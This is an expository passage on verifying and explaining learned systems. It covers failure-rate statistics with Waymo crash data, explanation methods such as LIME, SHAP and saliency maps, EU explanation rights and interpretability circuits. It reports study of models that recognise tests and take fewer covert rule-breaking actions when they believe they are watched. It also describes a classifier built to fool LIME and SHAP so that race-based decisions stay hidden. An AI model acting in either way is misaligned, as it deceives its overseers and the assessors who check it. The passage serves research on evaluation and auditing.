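In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same arithmetic to automated cars. Crashes in the United States were killing about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that automated cars have a fatality rate no higher than this, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate the cars'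 safety by test driving alone before selling them.

The strongest counterexample comes from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, which accumulated its miles while carrying passengers. The latest peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the study found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections, and a significant reduction in single-vehicle crashes that caused injuries. An earlier study by Kusano's team, covering 7.1 million miles, found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had.

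Waymo has since published figures covering 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. Journal reviewers have not checked these results, but the company uses the methods of its published studies and identifies the crashes so that others can repeat the analysis.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
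| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The injury figures imply about 183 crashes, while the benchmark predicts about 1,024, so chance cannot explain the difference. Waymo adjusts the benchmark by raising the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without that correction, Waymo's rate would still be about 74 per cent lower than the human rate.

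An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, reached a similar conclusion. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million driverless miles. Companies must report even minor bumps to the government, so the IIHS researchers had to judge which ones an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. They counted only 22 per cent of 736 reported crashes involving automated vehicles, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. Results also varied by city, with 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco and 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

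These data strongly support the claim that Waymo's service, in those cities and years, was involved in fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. They can do so because injury crashes are fairly common. At the human rate in Waymo's comparison, only 800,000 miles without an injury crash would have suggested an improvement.

Deaths are much rarer. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate since 2014 at about 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Even if nobody had died in a crash involving a Waymo car, 271.3 million miles would give an upper bound of 1.1 on Waymo's fatal crash rate, at the bottom of the human range. One death would raise the bound to about 1.7. Waymo's published categories combine deaths with serious injuries, and its figures imply about three crashes in that combined category. That is good evidence of fewer severe crashes overall,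 but it does not establish a lower death rate. The national rate also includes motorways, which Waymo's benchmarks leave out.

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics of the comparison argue that human averages include old cars and distracted drivers, so the result may largely show the value of automatic emergency braking. It also reports safety engineer Philip Koopman's view that company dashboards can serve as publicity and play down unusual situations and minor incidents. The first criticism matters to someone comparing Waymo with a careful driver in a new car, but the average driver is a reasonable comparison for a city deciding whether to allow driverless taxis on its streets today.

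The evidence also concerns a complete service, including its sensors, choice of roads and operating rules, so it does not show how reliable any one learned model in the car is. It is of little use for judging another company's cars, or Waymo's own cars in a city with different weather. It also became available only after the cars were carrying passengers. Waymo describes the data as retrospective and says it uses the separate methods in its safety case to judge whether its system is ready for the road.

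### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent and resemble real use, and that the system stays the same. Tests of learned systems often violate these assumptions, and running more tests does not correct the error.

Suppose the company tests its detector on 30,000 malicious files without a miss. Next month, one malicious file in 100 belongs to a family that the test did not include, and the detector misses half of that family. Its overall miss rate is then at least one in 200, which is 50 times the bound the company calculated. The test files may also not be independent. If they are slight variations on 50 programs, and the detector treats all the variants of a program alike, the company has effectively run only 50 trials, and the upper bound is 6 per cent instead of 0.01 per cent.

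Each update restarts the count of failure-free trials, because trials of the old version do not test the new one. A company that retrains the detector weekly would need 30,000 new malicious files every week to keep making the same claim by testing alone. It can reuse some of the old evidence if it has separate grounds to believe that the new version is no worse. The same applies to Waymo's 271 million miles if the company changed its software during that driving.

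Developers are tempted to reuse old test files, but these may have leaked into the training data, in which case the model may score well on them by memorising the answers. If the company knew which files had leaked, and they were a fifth of its 30,000, it could discard them and claim a bound of one in 8,000. Often nobody can tell which ones leaked, particularly for language models whose training text includes much of the public internet.

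Language models can also respond differently when the input looks like a test. A scenario with a made-up office, three employees and an email that seems to invite misconduct may look more like an evaluation than real correspondence. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, which examined the reasoning text that models write before answering. During one experimental OpenAI training run, the rate at which this text referred to being tested rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent.

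To test whether such references affected the model's behaviour, the researchers altered the reasoning text to strengthen or remove the signs of test recognition. Models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when the text indicated a test, and more when it did not. A clean test record can therefore overstate how well a model will behave in use. The 20.6 per cent figure covers only cases in which the model wrote about a test, so it may understate how often signs of a test affected the output.

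This completely undermines the rule of three for the email assistant. Suppose it never leaks a document when the input looks like a test, but leaks one in every 100 real conversations. It would pass every recognisable test, whether the company ran thirty thousand or thirty million. The company would learn more from a few hundred tests that the model cannot distinguish from ordinary mail.

### Getting more from fewer tests

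Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. That knowledge can reduce the number of tests needed, but it is hard to use without assuming too much. Conservative Bayesian inference addresses this by requiring only one or two beliefs from reviewers and assuming the worst case for everything else.

Suppose that evidence other than the tests persuades reviewers, with probability θ, that the detector's miss rate is no more than a very small value, ε. They want to show that the rate is no more than a larger value, b. They have no opinion about what the rate would be if they are wrong about ε, so the method assumes the least helpful possibility, a rate just above b. A far worse detector would probably have failed during the tests, while one just above b could easily have passed them. After n tests with no misses, the reviewers' confidence that the rate is no more than b is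 at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

Let b be one in 10,000 and ε one in 100,000. If θ is 90 per cent, about 8,300 clean tests are enough for 95 per cent confidence, compared with 30,000 under the rule of three. More sceptical reviewers need more tests than the rule of three gives, about 32,700 if θ is 50 per cent and 57,000 if it is 10 per cent.

This method cannot support claims about extremely rare failures. If b is one in a billion hours and ε is a tenth of that, reviewers who start with 90 per cent confidence still need about 95,000 years of failure-free operation. Nearly all their confidence must therefore come from the initial belief. For a conventional program, that belief can rest on a clear specification and a readable design. For a learned model, it is hard to say what could justify 90 per cent confidence before testing, and reviewers who simply assume it still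 have to justify the assumption.

Another way to reduce the number of tests needed is to record more than success or failure. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2019), in *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, consider an unmanned aircraft whose neural network uses camera images to estimate how far the nose wheel is from the centre line of the runway. They model the size of the network's errors and the uncertainty about them, and relate these to the probability that the aircraft strays beyond a permitted distance from the line. A pass-or-fail test would record an error of half the limit only as a success, but the size of that error helps engineers estimate how often larger ones will occur.

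Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) apply a related idea to language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Developers can often calculate the probability that a model will give a specified harmful answer to a given query, even if that probability is too small for the answer to appear in any practical number of attempts. The researchers calculate this probability for many queries and look at the largest values. The statistics of extremes suggests that these values grow predictably as the number of queries increases. If p is the largest probability found, −ln(−ln p) rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries.

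In a hypothetical case, the most dangerous of 100 queries has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing the harmful answer, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a one-in-a-million chance. On the line through these two points, the exponent of the probability shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in queries. The chance would be about one in 10,000 for the worst of 10,000 queries and about one in 60 for the worst of a million. A tester who asked the first 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly see no failures and might consider the model safe, but the forecast predicts failures well before the model reaches a million users. In practice, developers would fit the line to many high probabilities instead of two.

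Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict several kinds of undesirable behaviour for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had used. Developers can therefore estimate how often some rare failures will occur with a practical amount of testing. But they have to specify the behaviour in advance, and the test queries have to come from the same distribution as real ones. The forecasts fail if the kinds of queries change after testing, and they do not cover an attacker who keeps rewording an email until the assistant sends him the salary list.

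## Explanations of single outputs

Tests can show roughly how often a model fails, but not why it gave a particular output. When the malware detector blocks a file that an employee needs, or a lender's model turns down an applicant, someone will want to know why. Researchers have developed methods for explaining a learned model's output after it is produced, and have tested whether those explanations are true.

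### Kinds of explanation and who needs them

A model is transparent if outsiders can inspect it, including its parameters and training data. It is interpretable if a person can follow how it gets from an input to an output. A company that publishes every parameter of its malware detector has made it transparent, but the detector is still not interpretable, because nobody can follow the arithmetic. An explanation says why the model produced an output, while a justification gives grounds for thinking that the output is right. Suppose the detector blocks a file only because it bears the marks of a certain compression tool. An analyst who finds that the file also encrypts documents can justify the block but has not explained it, because the encryption did not affect the detector's output.

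An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually caused the output, and plausible if it sounds right to the person reading it. "The detector blocked this file because it encrypts documents" is plausible but, in this case, false. It could do harm, because an analyst who believed it would expect the detector to catch ransomware packed with a different tool. Faithfulness is not enough either, because a complete record of the detector's calculations would be faithful but almost no one could use it.

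Different users need different things from an explanation. If the email assistant has sent a confidential document to a stranger, an engineer looking for the fault needs to know which part of the input caused it. She needs a faithful answer, but it can be technical. An operator who has a minute to decide whether to release a blocked file needs an explanation that helps him tell correct blocks from mistaken ones. If the explanations are equally convincing in both cases, they don't help him decide.

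An assessor checks a claim about the whole system, for example that a lender's model does not use race. A few explained outputs are only a sample of what the system does, and the supplier may want to mislead her. A person contesting a decision needs to know which facts about him the model used, whether they are correct, and what would have changed the result.

Rhode advises builders to consider who the explanation is for, and whether that audience needs it to make a decision in real time or to investigate afterwards. She also distinguishes global explanations, which identify the features that matter most across all of a model's outputs, from local ones, which concern a single output. LIME, Shapley values and counterfactuals are all local.

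### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) approximates a complex model with a simple one in the neighbourhood of a single input. To explain a file's score, a program makes many altered copies of the file's features and runs the detector on each. It then fits a weighted sum of the features to the resulting scores, so that the fit is closest for copies that resemble the original. The weights in this sum are the explanation. In the notation of Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, the program looks for the simple model g that minimises

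Σ π(x′) [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g).

Here f is the detector, x′ is an altered copy, π(x′) is larger for copies closer to the original, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of features g uses.

LIME's explanation depends on how widely the altered copies of the input vary. Suppose a detector scores a program 1 if it opens more than ten documents a second and 0 otherwise. The program being explained opens nine. If the copies range from 8.5 to 9.5, they all score 0, and LIME reports that the rate has no effect. If they are spread evenly from 7 to 11 and weighted equally, the best-fitting straight line rises by about 0.28 for each extra document per second. Each explanation is right for its own range, but users often do not know which range the software used.

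### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payout among the players who earned it. SHAP, a widely used method, applies them to a model's features. It starts with every feature absent, adds the features one at a time, and records how much the output changes when each one arrives. A feature's score is its average contribution over all possible orders. If there are only two features, A and B, the score for A is

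φ(A) = ½ [v(A) − v(none)] + ½ [v(A and B) − v(B)],

where v is the output when only the named features are present.

One hypothetical detector blocks a program only if it both encrypts documents and deletes backups, while another blocks a program that does either.

| What the program does | Rule needing both | Rule needing either |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Encrypts documents | 0 | 1 |
| Deletes backups | 0 | 1 |
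| Both | 1 | 1 |

Both detectors block a program that does both. Under the rule that requires both features, the first feature added contributes 0 and the second contributes 1. Under the rule that requires only one, the first contributes 1 and the second contributes 0. Each feature comes first in one of the two orders, so each scores 0.5 under either rule.

The two rules nevertheless respond differently when a feature changes. If the malware author stops deleting backups, his program gets past the first detector, but the second still blocks it. An engineer who saw only the Shapley values could not tell which detector the program would evade. The values correctly divide credit for the output, but two numbers can't show how the features work together, which the engineer needs to know to predict what would happen if one changed.

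A model with 20 features has more than a million feature combinations, so software usually evaluates only a sample. The software also needs a way to represent an absent feature, since most models require a value for every input. SHAP substitutes values from a background set of other examples, so the scores depend on the choice of examples.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, a lender approves a loan if the applicant's income in thousands, minus 5 for each missed payment, is at least 25. An applicant who earns 30,000 and has missed two payments scores 20, so the lender refuses her. She would have got the loan with an income of 35,000, or with one fewer missed payment.

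Anyone who can run the model can check such a statement by entering the changed data. The statement would also distinguish the two detectors above, because evading the first takes one change and evading the second takes two. With the email assistant, an engineer could delete a suspicious sentence from the incoming mail and rerun the assistant, several times if its output varies, to see whether it still sends the document.

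There are usually many counterfactuals, and whoever chooses among them shapes what the applicant learns. One about a missed payment is useless to her as advice, because she cannot undo the missed payment. However, if the lender has recorded the payment as missed by mistake, she needs that counterfactual to contest the refusal.

The search for the smallest change to an input that alters a model's answer is also the search for an adversarial example. For a picture, the result may be noise too faint to see, which correctly shows how the model behaves but is useless as an explanation. Developers therefore have to restrict the search to changes that mean something to people. That is feasible for a table of income and payments, but nobody has an exact rule for which changes to a photograph are meaningful.

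### Testing whether explanations are faithful

Explanations of an image classifier's outputs are often saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests of such maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced a trained network's parameters with random values, layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. This network did no better than guessing on new pictures. If a map shows what a network has learned, it should change greatly in both tests.

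Two methods passed: the plain gradient, which measures how the output responds to a small change in each pixel, and GradCAM, which works from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because they produced almost the same maps after the researchers erased what the network had learned. Their maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects in a picture without a trained model.

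Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one. After randomisation, its maps no longer matched the originals on which pixels counted for or against the answer, but a viewer could still make out the shape of the bird in the photograph. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, a 2023 review, describes a similar case in which many methods produced sensible-looking maps of a handwritten zero for a network trained on random labels. People who judge a map by eye may therefore be responding to the picture rather than to what the network has learned.

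Passing these tests is only a minimum, since a map can change with the network and still be misleading. Failing them may not be conclusive either. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) reports that other researchers reformulated the tests using composite images, and that Guided Backpropagation passed the new version. It also cites work that found common measures of faithfulness unreliable. There is thus no agreed standard for judging the methods.

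Slack and colleagues asked whether a dishonest supplier could control an explanation. Using real data on criminal defendants, communities and loan applicants, they built classifiers that based their decisions solely on race or sex. LIME and SHAP both work by altering inputs, and the altered copies often look unlike real records. They therefore trained a second model to recognise the copies. The combined system applied the biased rule to real records and a harmless rule to anything that looked like an altered copy.

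In the data on defendants and communities, LIME ranked an irrelevant feature first for every record in the final test, though race alone had determined the real decisions. In the loan data, it ranked an irrelevant feature first for 91 per cent of records. SHAP was harder to fool. The attack removed race or sex from first place in 84 to 100 per cent of cases when the harmless rule used one feature, and in about 70 per cent when it used two. The disguise also interfered with the biased rule, which the versions built to fool SHAP reproduced on only 75 to 91 per cent of real records. *SHLIME* (2025) concerns a defence of both methods against this attack, so researchers were still working on the weakness six years later.

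The attack matters most to the assessor, because the supplier may have something to hide. She can use a simpler test that compares the system's decisions on real records for people of different races, and so does not depend on altered copies that the system can recognise. A rule based only on race would be obvious at once, but subtler bias would be harder to separate from legitimate differences between applicants.

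### When explanations disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same output, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. The team then compared six methods on four datasets of tables, text and pictures. For a model that sorts news stories by topic, they looked at the eleven words that each method ranked highest. For most pairs of methods, on average fewer than about one word in ten appeared in the same position on both lists.

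Measured agreement was higher on the data about defendants, partly because of how the researchers measured it. Each record had seven features and they compared the top five, so any two lists had to share at least three. On pictures, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when both scored the same large patches, while some gradient methods that scored individual pixels hardly agreed.

Two explanation methods can give different results for the same output without either being wrong. Suppose a model's score is 3a + b, where a is 1 and b is 10. A method that measures sensitivity ranks a first, because a unit change in a moves the score three times as much as a unit change in b, while one that measures contribution ranks b first, because b adds 10 of the 13 points. Someone who knows what each method measures can use both results.

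Many practitioners apparently do not know how to choose between conflicting explanations. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to about two dozen researchers and engineers, and asked which they would rely on and why. In 86 per cent of the responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. An explanation chosen in that way is weak evidence in an assurance case. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more often. Users would then have to choose less often, but two explanations that agree can still both be unfaithful to the model.

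### Theorems about attribution

SHAP and Integrated Gradients are attribution methods, which score each feature for its part in the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit on any attribution method that is complete and linear, as these two are. A complete method's scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline, such as the background set in SHAP. In a linear method, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Both properties sound desirable and are part of why people trust these methods.

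For example, a lender's model might estimate the probability of repayment from income alone, giving 0.4 for a baseline applicant who earns 20,000 and 0.6 for a real applicant who earns 30,000. Completeness then requires a score of +0.2 for income. The estimate may still be rising at 30,000, or it may have peaked at 27,000 and begun to fall. The score is +0.2 either way, so the applicant cannot infer from it whether earning slightly more would raise her estimate.

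Bilodeau and colleagues showed that this is a general problem. For any behaviour near the input and any score, a flexible enough type of model can have both, because its behaviour far from the input can be whatever makes the sum come out right. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough. It follows that any rule for judging a feature from its score alone satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

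Sensitivity is the rule's guaranteed minimum probability of labelling a feature as relevant when it matters, and specificity is its guaranteed minimum probability of labelling a feature as irrelevant when it does not. If the sensitivity is 80 per cent, the specificity is at most 20 per cent. Labelling 80 per cent of features as relevant at random, without examining the model, would do equally well.

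The theorem describes the worst case, and the methods might work better on models trained on real data. The researchers therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five containing tables and three containing pictures. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range to measure its true effect, then checked whether the scores predicted it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME, which use only the model's behaviour near the input, did much better on some of the tables. On pictures, every method was close to guessing.

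The theorem rules out only a guaranteed inference from one kind of score to one kind of conclusion. Bilodeau and colleagues describe a direct alternative, which is to run the model many times on changed inputs and observe the output. In their example, a user wants to know whether changing ten features by up to 5 per cent can move the output by more than 1 per cent. About 20,000 runs give a better than 90 per cent chance of detecting such an effect, with no false alarms, provided that the output cannot change too steeply. By the same formula, five runs are enough for a single feature. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method suits precise questions about a few features.

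*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related limit. If even one group of features is correlated, separate scores for each feature cannot represent some very simple functions, but scores for whole groups can. Group scores might help in cases like the two detectors described earlier, where the Shapley values lacked information about the pair, but someone still has to find the right groups.

### The case for interpretable models

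In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people should avoid the problem altogether. In outline, her argument runs as follows:

1. An explanation produced afterwards is a simpler approximation of the model. If it matched the model everywhere, people could use it in the model's place, so it must be wrong for some inputs.
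2. Users cannot reliably tell when it is wrong.
3. In high-stakes decisions, such as those about bail or medical treatment, a wrong account of the reasons can cause serious harm.
4. For many such decisions, developers who make the effort can build an interpretable model that is about as accurate.
5. They should therefore use the interpretable model.

The first premise is true of LIME. Slack and colleagues summarise a related complaint from Rudin, that such explanations present correlations instead of the model's computation. The premise does not apply to a counterfactual, which describes exactly how the model responds to one changed input. The experiments on saliency maps, deception and disagreement strongly support the second premise, at least for the methods they covered.

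The fourth premise is an empirical claim, and most of the dispute concerns it. It is most credible for tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as income or number of arrests. For these, a short list of rules or a small decision tree may be nearly as accurate as a neural network, and developers can check by building both. Krishna and colleagues note, however, that complex models often achieve higher accuracy. For some problems, Rhode suggests training a neural network and then transferring what it has learned to an interpretable model. If developers put the interpretable model into service, its rules are the real reasons for its outputs, but if they keep the network and use the interpretable model only to explain it, the first premise applies again.

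Critics reply that no known interpretable model matches neural networks on images or open-ended language. Part of the difficulty is that a rule about the brightness of a single pixel means nothing to a radiologist, whereas a loan officer can understand a rule about income. Some image classifiers compare parts of a picture with stored examples that people can inspect, but a neural network still computes the similarity. No set of rules short enough for a person to follow could draft the email assistant's replies. Rudin's argument therefore applies to many kinds of decisions about people, but much less to the systems that are hardest to explain.

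Even a readable model does not guarantee better decisions. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at noticing and correcting the models' mistakes.

### Performance instead of explanation

Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argue that doctors and regulators should put less weight on explanations of individual outputs and more on careful validation of a model's performance. Doctors already prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work. On this view, a heat map over an X-ray may only give false reassurance. If it highlights a lung, the doctor still has to guess what about the lung influenced the model, and will probably assume it was something medically sensible.

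An operator, such as a radiologist deciding whether to rely on an output, learns more from the model's record on similar patients and equipment than from an explanation that may not reflect how the model produced the output. But a good record applies only to conditions like those of the test, and explanations can sometimes expose a weakness that testing misses. If a model relies on a hospital's watermark in the corner of its X-rays, it may score well on every test at that hospital and fail elsewhere. An engineer who suspects this can cover the watermark and run the model again.

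A model's good overall record does not show whether a particular decision is correct. If a lender's model is right about 95 per cent of applicants, one in 20 receives a wrong decision. An applicant who has been refused wants to know whether he is one of them, and he cannot learn this from the model's accuracy rate.

### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union decided what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, told her little more than that it had given certain data about her equal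 weight. The information it sent her even indicated that her credit standing was very good.

The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, because its main purpose is to let people challenge the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. A company that considers some of the information a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

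*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, provides a second right, to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in an annex to the Act, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the affected person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, which concerns decisions made solely by automated means, it can also apply when a person makes the final decision. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

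It is less clear when people can start to use this right. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the original date, 2 August 2026. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has since postponed several sections of the Act for the listed systems to 2 December 2027. Those sections include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, but not Article 86 itself. A company might therefore argue that the right has no practical effect until those rules apply.

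Whether current methods can meet these requirements depends on the model. A lender that uses a short scoring rule can state which data it used, how it used them and what would have changed the result. A lender that uses a neural network can also list the data, provide a counterfactual and check that the counterfactual is true. Describing the principles actually applied is harder. Shapley values are concise and look like such a description, but two models that work quite differently can have the same values. For decisions based on tables of personal data, the surest way to comply is to use an interpretable model, as Rudin recommends.

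The Austrian case also shows why someone outside the company must be able to check an explanation. The customer could see that what she had been told did not fit the refusal, but she could not find out which part was wrong. An authority with access to the model can test a counterfactual by entering the changed data, but it has no equally simple way to test a statement about the principles a neural network applies.

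## Explanations from a model's internals and from its own words

Most of the methods described so far change a model's inputs and record how its outputs change. An authority that wants to know which principles a neural network actually applies has two other sources of evidence. Researchers can trace the computations inside the network, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. With a language model, they can also read its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning text it writes before its answer.

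### Why single neurons mix concepts

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron combines its inputs into a single number, its activation. Most neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to explain the network by finding out what each neuron responds to. According to *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025), this is likely because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to spread each concept over many of them. Researchers call this superposition.

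Two neurons can represent three concepts. In a toy version of the email assistant, the topic of passwords produces the activations (1, 0), invoices (−0.5, 0.87) and holidays (−0.5, −0.87). On a graph, these are three arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart. The first neuron alone can't distinguish invoices from holidays, because its value is −0.5 for both.

Someone who knows the three directions can tell the topics apart by computing a score for each one. She multiplies each activation by the corresponding number in the topic's direction and adds the two results. An email about invoices scores 1 for invoices and −0.5 for the other two topics, so she can ignore anything below zero. An email about both passwords and invoices produces (0.5, 0.87), and each of those topics scores about 0.5. But if an email covers all three topics, the activations cancel to (0, 0) and every score is zero. Superposition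 therefore works only if few of the concepts occur together. This is usually true of text, because a sentence involves very few of the concepts a model might need.

### Separating the concepts

In a real model nobody knows the directions in advance. Researchers try to find them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the first network's activations. It converts the activations x into a longer list of numbers, a₁, a₂ and so on, and then rebuilds x from that list. Each number measures the strength of one feature, and each feature has its own direction, dᵢ. In its basic form, training minimises

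‖x − Σ aᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ aᵢ, with every aᵢ at least 0.

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises the use of many features at once, and λ sets how heavily. In the toy assistant, adding the same amount of all three features doesn't change the rebuilt activations, because the features' directions cancel. Strengths of 0 for passwords, 1 for invoices and 0 for holidays therefore rebuild the invoice email's activations, but so do strengths of 5, 6 and 5. The second term steers training towards the first set, which a person can interpret.

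The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate a feature's strength. If the true strength is 1, the estimate a that minimises the training loss, (1 − a)² + λa, is 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, the estimate is 0.9. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues changed the design to reduce unwanted effects of the penalty.

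The feature directions that training produces have no names, so researchers label each one by reading the passages in which it is most active and judging what those passages have in common.

### From features to circuits

Features show which concepts a model represents, but not how one leads to another. To trace these connections, Ameisen and colleagues built a replacement model. They trained a network similar to a sparse autoencoder to reproduce the output of the layers that process each token separately, then substituted its features for those layers' neurons.

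For a given prompt, the contribution of an earlier feature s to a later feature t is

A = aₛ × w,

where aₛ is the strength of s and w is the weight of the connection between them. If a feature for Dallas has strength 2 and its connection to a feature for Texas has weight 0.8, it contributes 1.6. The total input to the Texas feature is the sum of all such contributions. Researchers draw the features as points and the contributions as arrows, and remove the least important ones. A group of connected features that together produce a behaviour is called a circuit.

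Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, using a replacement with 30 million features. Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continued with "Austin". It might have combined two facts or reproduced a memorised association between Dallas and Austin, and the diagram showed both. Features for Dallas contributed to features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin", but there was also a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

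The diagram describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. The researchers tested it by suppressing the Dallas features in the original model, which weakened the Texas features and led the model to name other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not produce that answer, so the model was using Texas as an intermediate step.

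Interventions can also confirm a surprising label for a feature. One feature was active when the model added a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and also in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the correct year, 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

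Other interventions did not work as expected. The model normally declines to answer questions about people it has no information on, and Lindsey and colleagues found features for unfamiliar names that seemed to contribute to these refusals. But activating those features did not stop the model from answering a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan. Many interventions in this part of the study worked only when the researchers pushed features far beyond their usual strength. They concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

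### How much of a model the methods cover

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their diagrams gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The replacement is also imperfect. Ameisen and colleagues tested replacements for a small 18-layer model, leaving out prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80 per cent confident. On the remaining prompts, the best replacement's most likely next token matched the original's half the time. To study a single prompt, they add corrections that make the outputs agree exactly, but nobody can interpret the corrections, and the corrected replacement may still compute the output differently from the original. The diagrams also omit part of the attention mechanism, so they show which information the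 model carried from one word to another but not why.

Anthropic published a cheaper method in July 2026. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for activations that make the model more likely to produce a particular word, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer ℓ, they calculate

J = average of ∂h(final, t′) ÷ ∂h(ℓ, t),

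where h(ℓ, t) is the list of activations at layer ℓ and word position t, and t′ is the same position or a later one. The result is a table of numbers that describes how a small change at layer ℓ affects the final layer, averaged over 1,000 prompts. By applying it to the activations at any point, researchers get a ranked list of words. They call the method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for such a table.

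In one test, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. When the model was partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, although neither number appeared in the prompt or the copied text. In another test, the model had to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model said it, and when the researchers swapped the direction for soccer with the one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps brought the new word into the model's five most likely answers in 88 per cent of trials.

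About 25 of these word directions are typically active at any point, and they account for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the activations. When the researchers strongly suppressed this part of the activations, accuracy on questions that combine two facts fell almost to zero, but the model still classified text and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. The lens therefore reveals part of the computation behind multi-step reasoning, but little of the model's remaining computation.

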